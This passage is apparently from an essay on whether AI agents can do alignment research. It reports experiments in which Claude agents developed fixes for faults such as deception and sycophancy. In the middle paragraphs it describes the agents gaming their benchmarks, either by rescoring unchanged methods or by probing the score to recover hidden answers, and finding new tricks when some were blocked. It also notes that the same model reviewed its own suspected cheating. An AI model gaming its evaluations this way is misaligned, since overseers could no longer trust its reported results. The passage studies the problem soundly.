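Carlsmith also accepts that assembling evidence into a safety assessment is partly conceptual, so he agrees with Bowkis and colleagues about where the difficulty lies. He hopes that developing expert-level AI researchers will not require major ideas that nobody can test. Bowkis and colleagues think fuzzy judgements matter from the start, because even the earliest assessments depend on them.

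Recent experiments support Carlsmith on work that can be scored. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to reduce ten faults in small models, including deception and sycophancy. For each fault, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five public benchmarks without making the model less capable. The best method for each fault closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap to a perfect score, and also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

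Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Over about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the safety gap on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

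Chen and colleagues reply to Bowkis and colleagues that in their own study "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". This removes the reviewer's judgement from each result, but someone still had to judge that the benchmarks measure deception and the other faults, and that good scores predict how a model will behave in use. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks are only proxies and that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

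Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), most often by scoring an unchanged method again to get a better result by chance. Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed the suspected cheating, so the agents and their reviewer may have shared blind spots.

In the weak-to-strong experiment, agents worked out some hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. The researchers had not foreseen the agents' tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Wen and colleagues could still understand the agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. They expect such methods to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results.

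There is no benchmark for a fault that nobody has noticed. Chen and colleagues propose training a model on the history of earlier generations of AI systems to predict which new faults will appear in the next generation. Researchers could test its predictions on already released systems, but only for faults that someone has since discovered.
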